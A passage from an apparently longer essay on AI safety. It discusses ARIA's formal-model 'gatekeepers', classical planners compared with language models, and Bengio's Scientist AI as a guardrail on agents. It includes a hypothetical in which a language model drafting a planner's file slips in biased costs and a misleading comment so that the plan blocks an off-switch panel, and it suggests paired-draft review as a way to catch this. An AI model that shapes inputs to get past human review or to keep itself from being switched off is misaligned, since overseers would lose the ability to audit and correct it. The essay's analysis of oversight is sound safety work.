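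An agent meant to do most human jobs needs to know about much more of the world, because its goals involve customers, colleagues and machines that people turn on and off. The theorem therefore supports the third step of the competitive objection for general agents, but it gives developers no reason to add more to the model of a planner that only parks crates.

Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows what information an agent's choices contain, not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also see a safety benefit, since people could extract a capable agent's model and use it to check plans. But Nayebi notes that the number of test goals in the original proof is proportional to n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The delivery problem with two parcels has 11,616 states, so with five actions and n = 50 this comes to about 34 billion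 goals. Richens and colleagues therefore call for extraction methods that scale better.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme was partly an attempt to overcome the competitive objection. Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety matters only if the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. The 2024 plan was to build "gatekeepers", which would let a powerful AI system act only if a formal model showed that the risk of harm was below an agreed limit.

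A gatekeeper uses the formal model to check the AI system's actions, without confining what the system knows. That model can include people and injuries. But like a confined planner, a gatekeeper depends on a model that people can read and audit and that is good enough for valuable work.

Dalrymple hoped to persuade the world's AI developers that gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In a simplified model of their rivalry, developers who believed this could all agree to use gatekeepers, and none would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

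The plan changed as AI advanced. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the programme's main machine-learning project. Every leading AI system of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the project was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help.

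Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for this work into tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy and transport, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

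The £18 million is weak evidence against formal models, because ARIA spent it on better tools for making them. ARIA's judgement about consensus supports the competitive objection more directly. Gatekeepers would have been most useful if developers had agreed not to deploy powerful AI without them, and ARIA came to think this was unlikely in time. But this is one funder's view of international politics, and it doesn't show whether a power company or hospital would buy such a system. The cancelled funding round would have been better evidence of that.

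### Where confined planners can compete

For tasks that fit into PDDL, a classical planner usually needs much less computing power than a language model. Corrêa and colleagues ran their classical planners on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and these typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Even when language models solve as many tasks as classical planners, they use orders of magnitude more energy and time. Classical planners also solved every elevator scheduling task, which no language model did.

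Competition can favour confinement when a company has the same kind of problem every day, because the company may prefer a confined program for being cheaper even if it doesn't care about off switches.

Regulated industries also have reasons to pay for systems they can audit. Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was keeping AI out, including medical devices, clinical trials and electricity grids. These were hopes about demand, but defence provides some evidence. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme called HACMS to develop software with mathematical proofs of correctness. According to Ammann, the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but the effort of producing proofs has historically grown quickly with the size of the system.

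*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to continue. The theorem suggests another limit on that pressure. Richens and colleagues point out that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where nobody can learn such a model, no general agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, so its developer may have little to offer over someone with a simple model of the few predictable things.

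### Supplied models that AI systems draft

AI may greatly reduce the work of writing models. Dalrymple wanted AI systems to extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, find equations in scientific papers and propose models from data alone. Corrêa and colleagues see promise in combining the guarantees of classical planners with language models' ability to handle ordinary language and incomplete descriptions.

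If a language model drafts the warehouse file and a person reviews it in four hours, the cost falls from $4,000 to about $400. The file then pays for itself after 80 tasks, which makes a confined planner competitive for many more jobs. If the review takes 30 hours, the file pays for itself only after 600 tasks.

Drafting the file also lets the language model's knowledge affect the plan. Suppose the language model has information that a crate in cell A makes interruptions less likely. It could assign a cost of 4 to cell A and 5 to cell B, and add a comment that the floor in cell B is rougher. The planner, using only the file, would then always choose cell A and block the panel. Premise 1, that the output depends only on the supplied model and the goal, would hold for the planner but not for the language model and planner together. The language model could instead use the same information to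 keep the panel clear, by leaving cell A off the list of free cells.

Ammann expects people's trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over finding proofs. ARIA is therefore funding tools that would show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Reviewers could also adapt the renaming test by asking for two drafts, based on descriptions that differ only in where the panel is, and checking whether the costs change with the panel's location. This would not expose an assumption that the language model makes every time, such as that panels are usually beside the nearer cell.

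### A rich model without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes keeping the rich model and removing the goals. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn theories that explain the world and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to people's questions. The disinterested predictor belongs to the same line of work. It can represent off switches but is designed to have no reason to influence them.

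The theorem is compatible with this bet, because it shows that general agents contain models and doesn't show the converse. But Richens and colleagues also point out that an accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. Somebody could therefore build a system with a goal around a predictor that has none. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely a run is to succeed with each cell, and a robot would use the better cell. An honest predictor would give cell A the better chance, so the robot would block the panel.

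Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky's tool applies here too, as it does to any sufficiently accurate predictor. But the predictor has an advantage over the crate planner because people can ask it about things they didn't think to model. If they ask what the operators would dislike about the plan, a good predictor's answer can include the panel.

A system might also acquire goals from its data. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well. To try to avoid this, Bengio proposes a system that estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing a text as its writer might.

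Scientist AI addresses the part of the competitive objection about knowledge better than the part about action, because customers often want a job done rather than advice about how to do it. Bengio also proposes using the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Customers would still get an agent, but each action would require an extra prediction.
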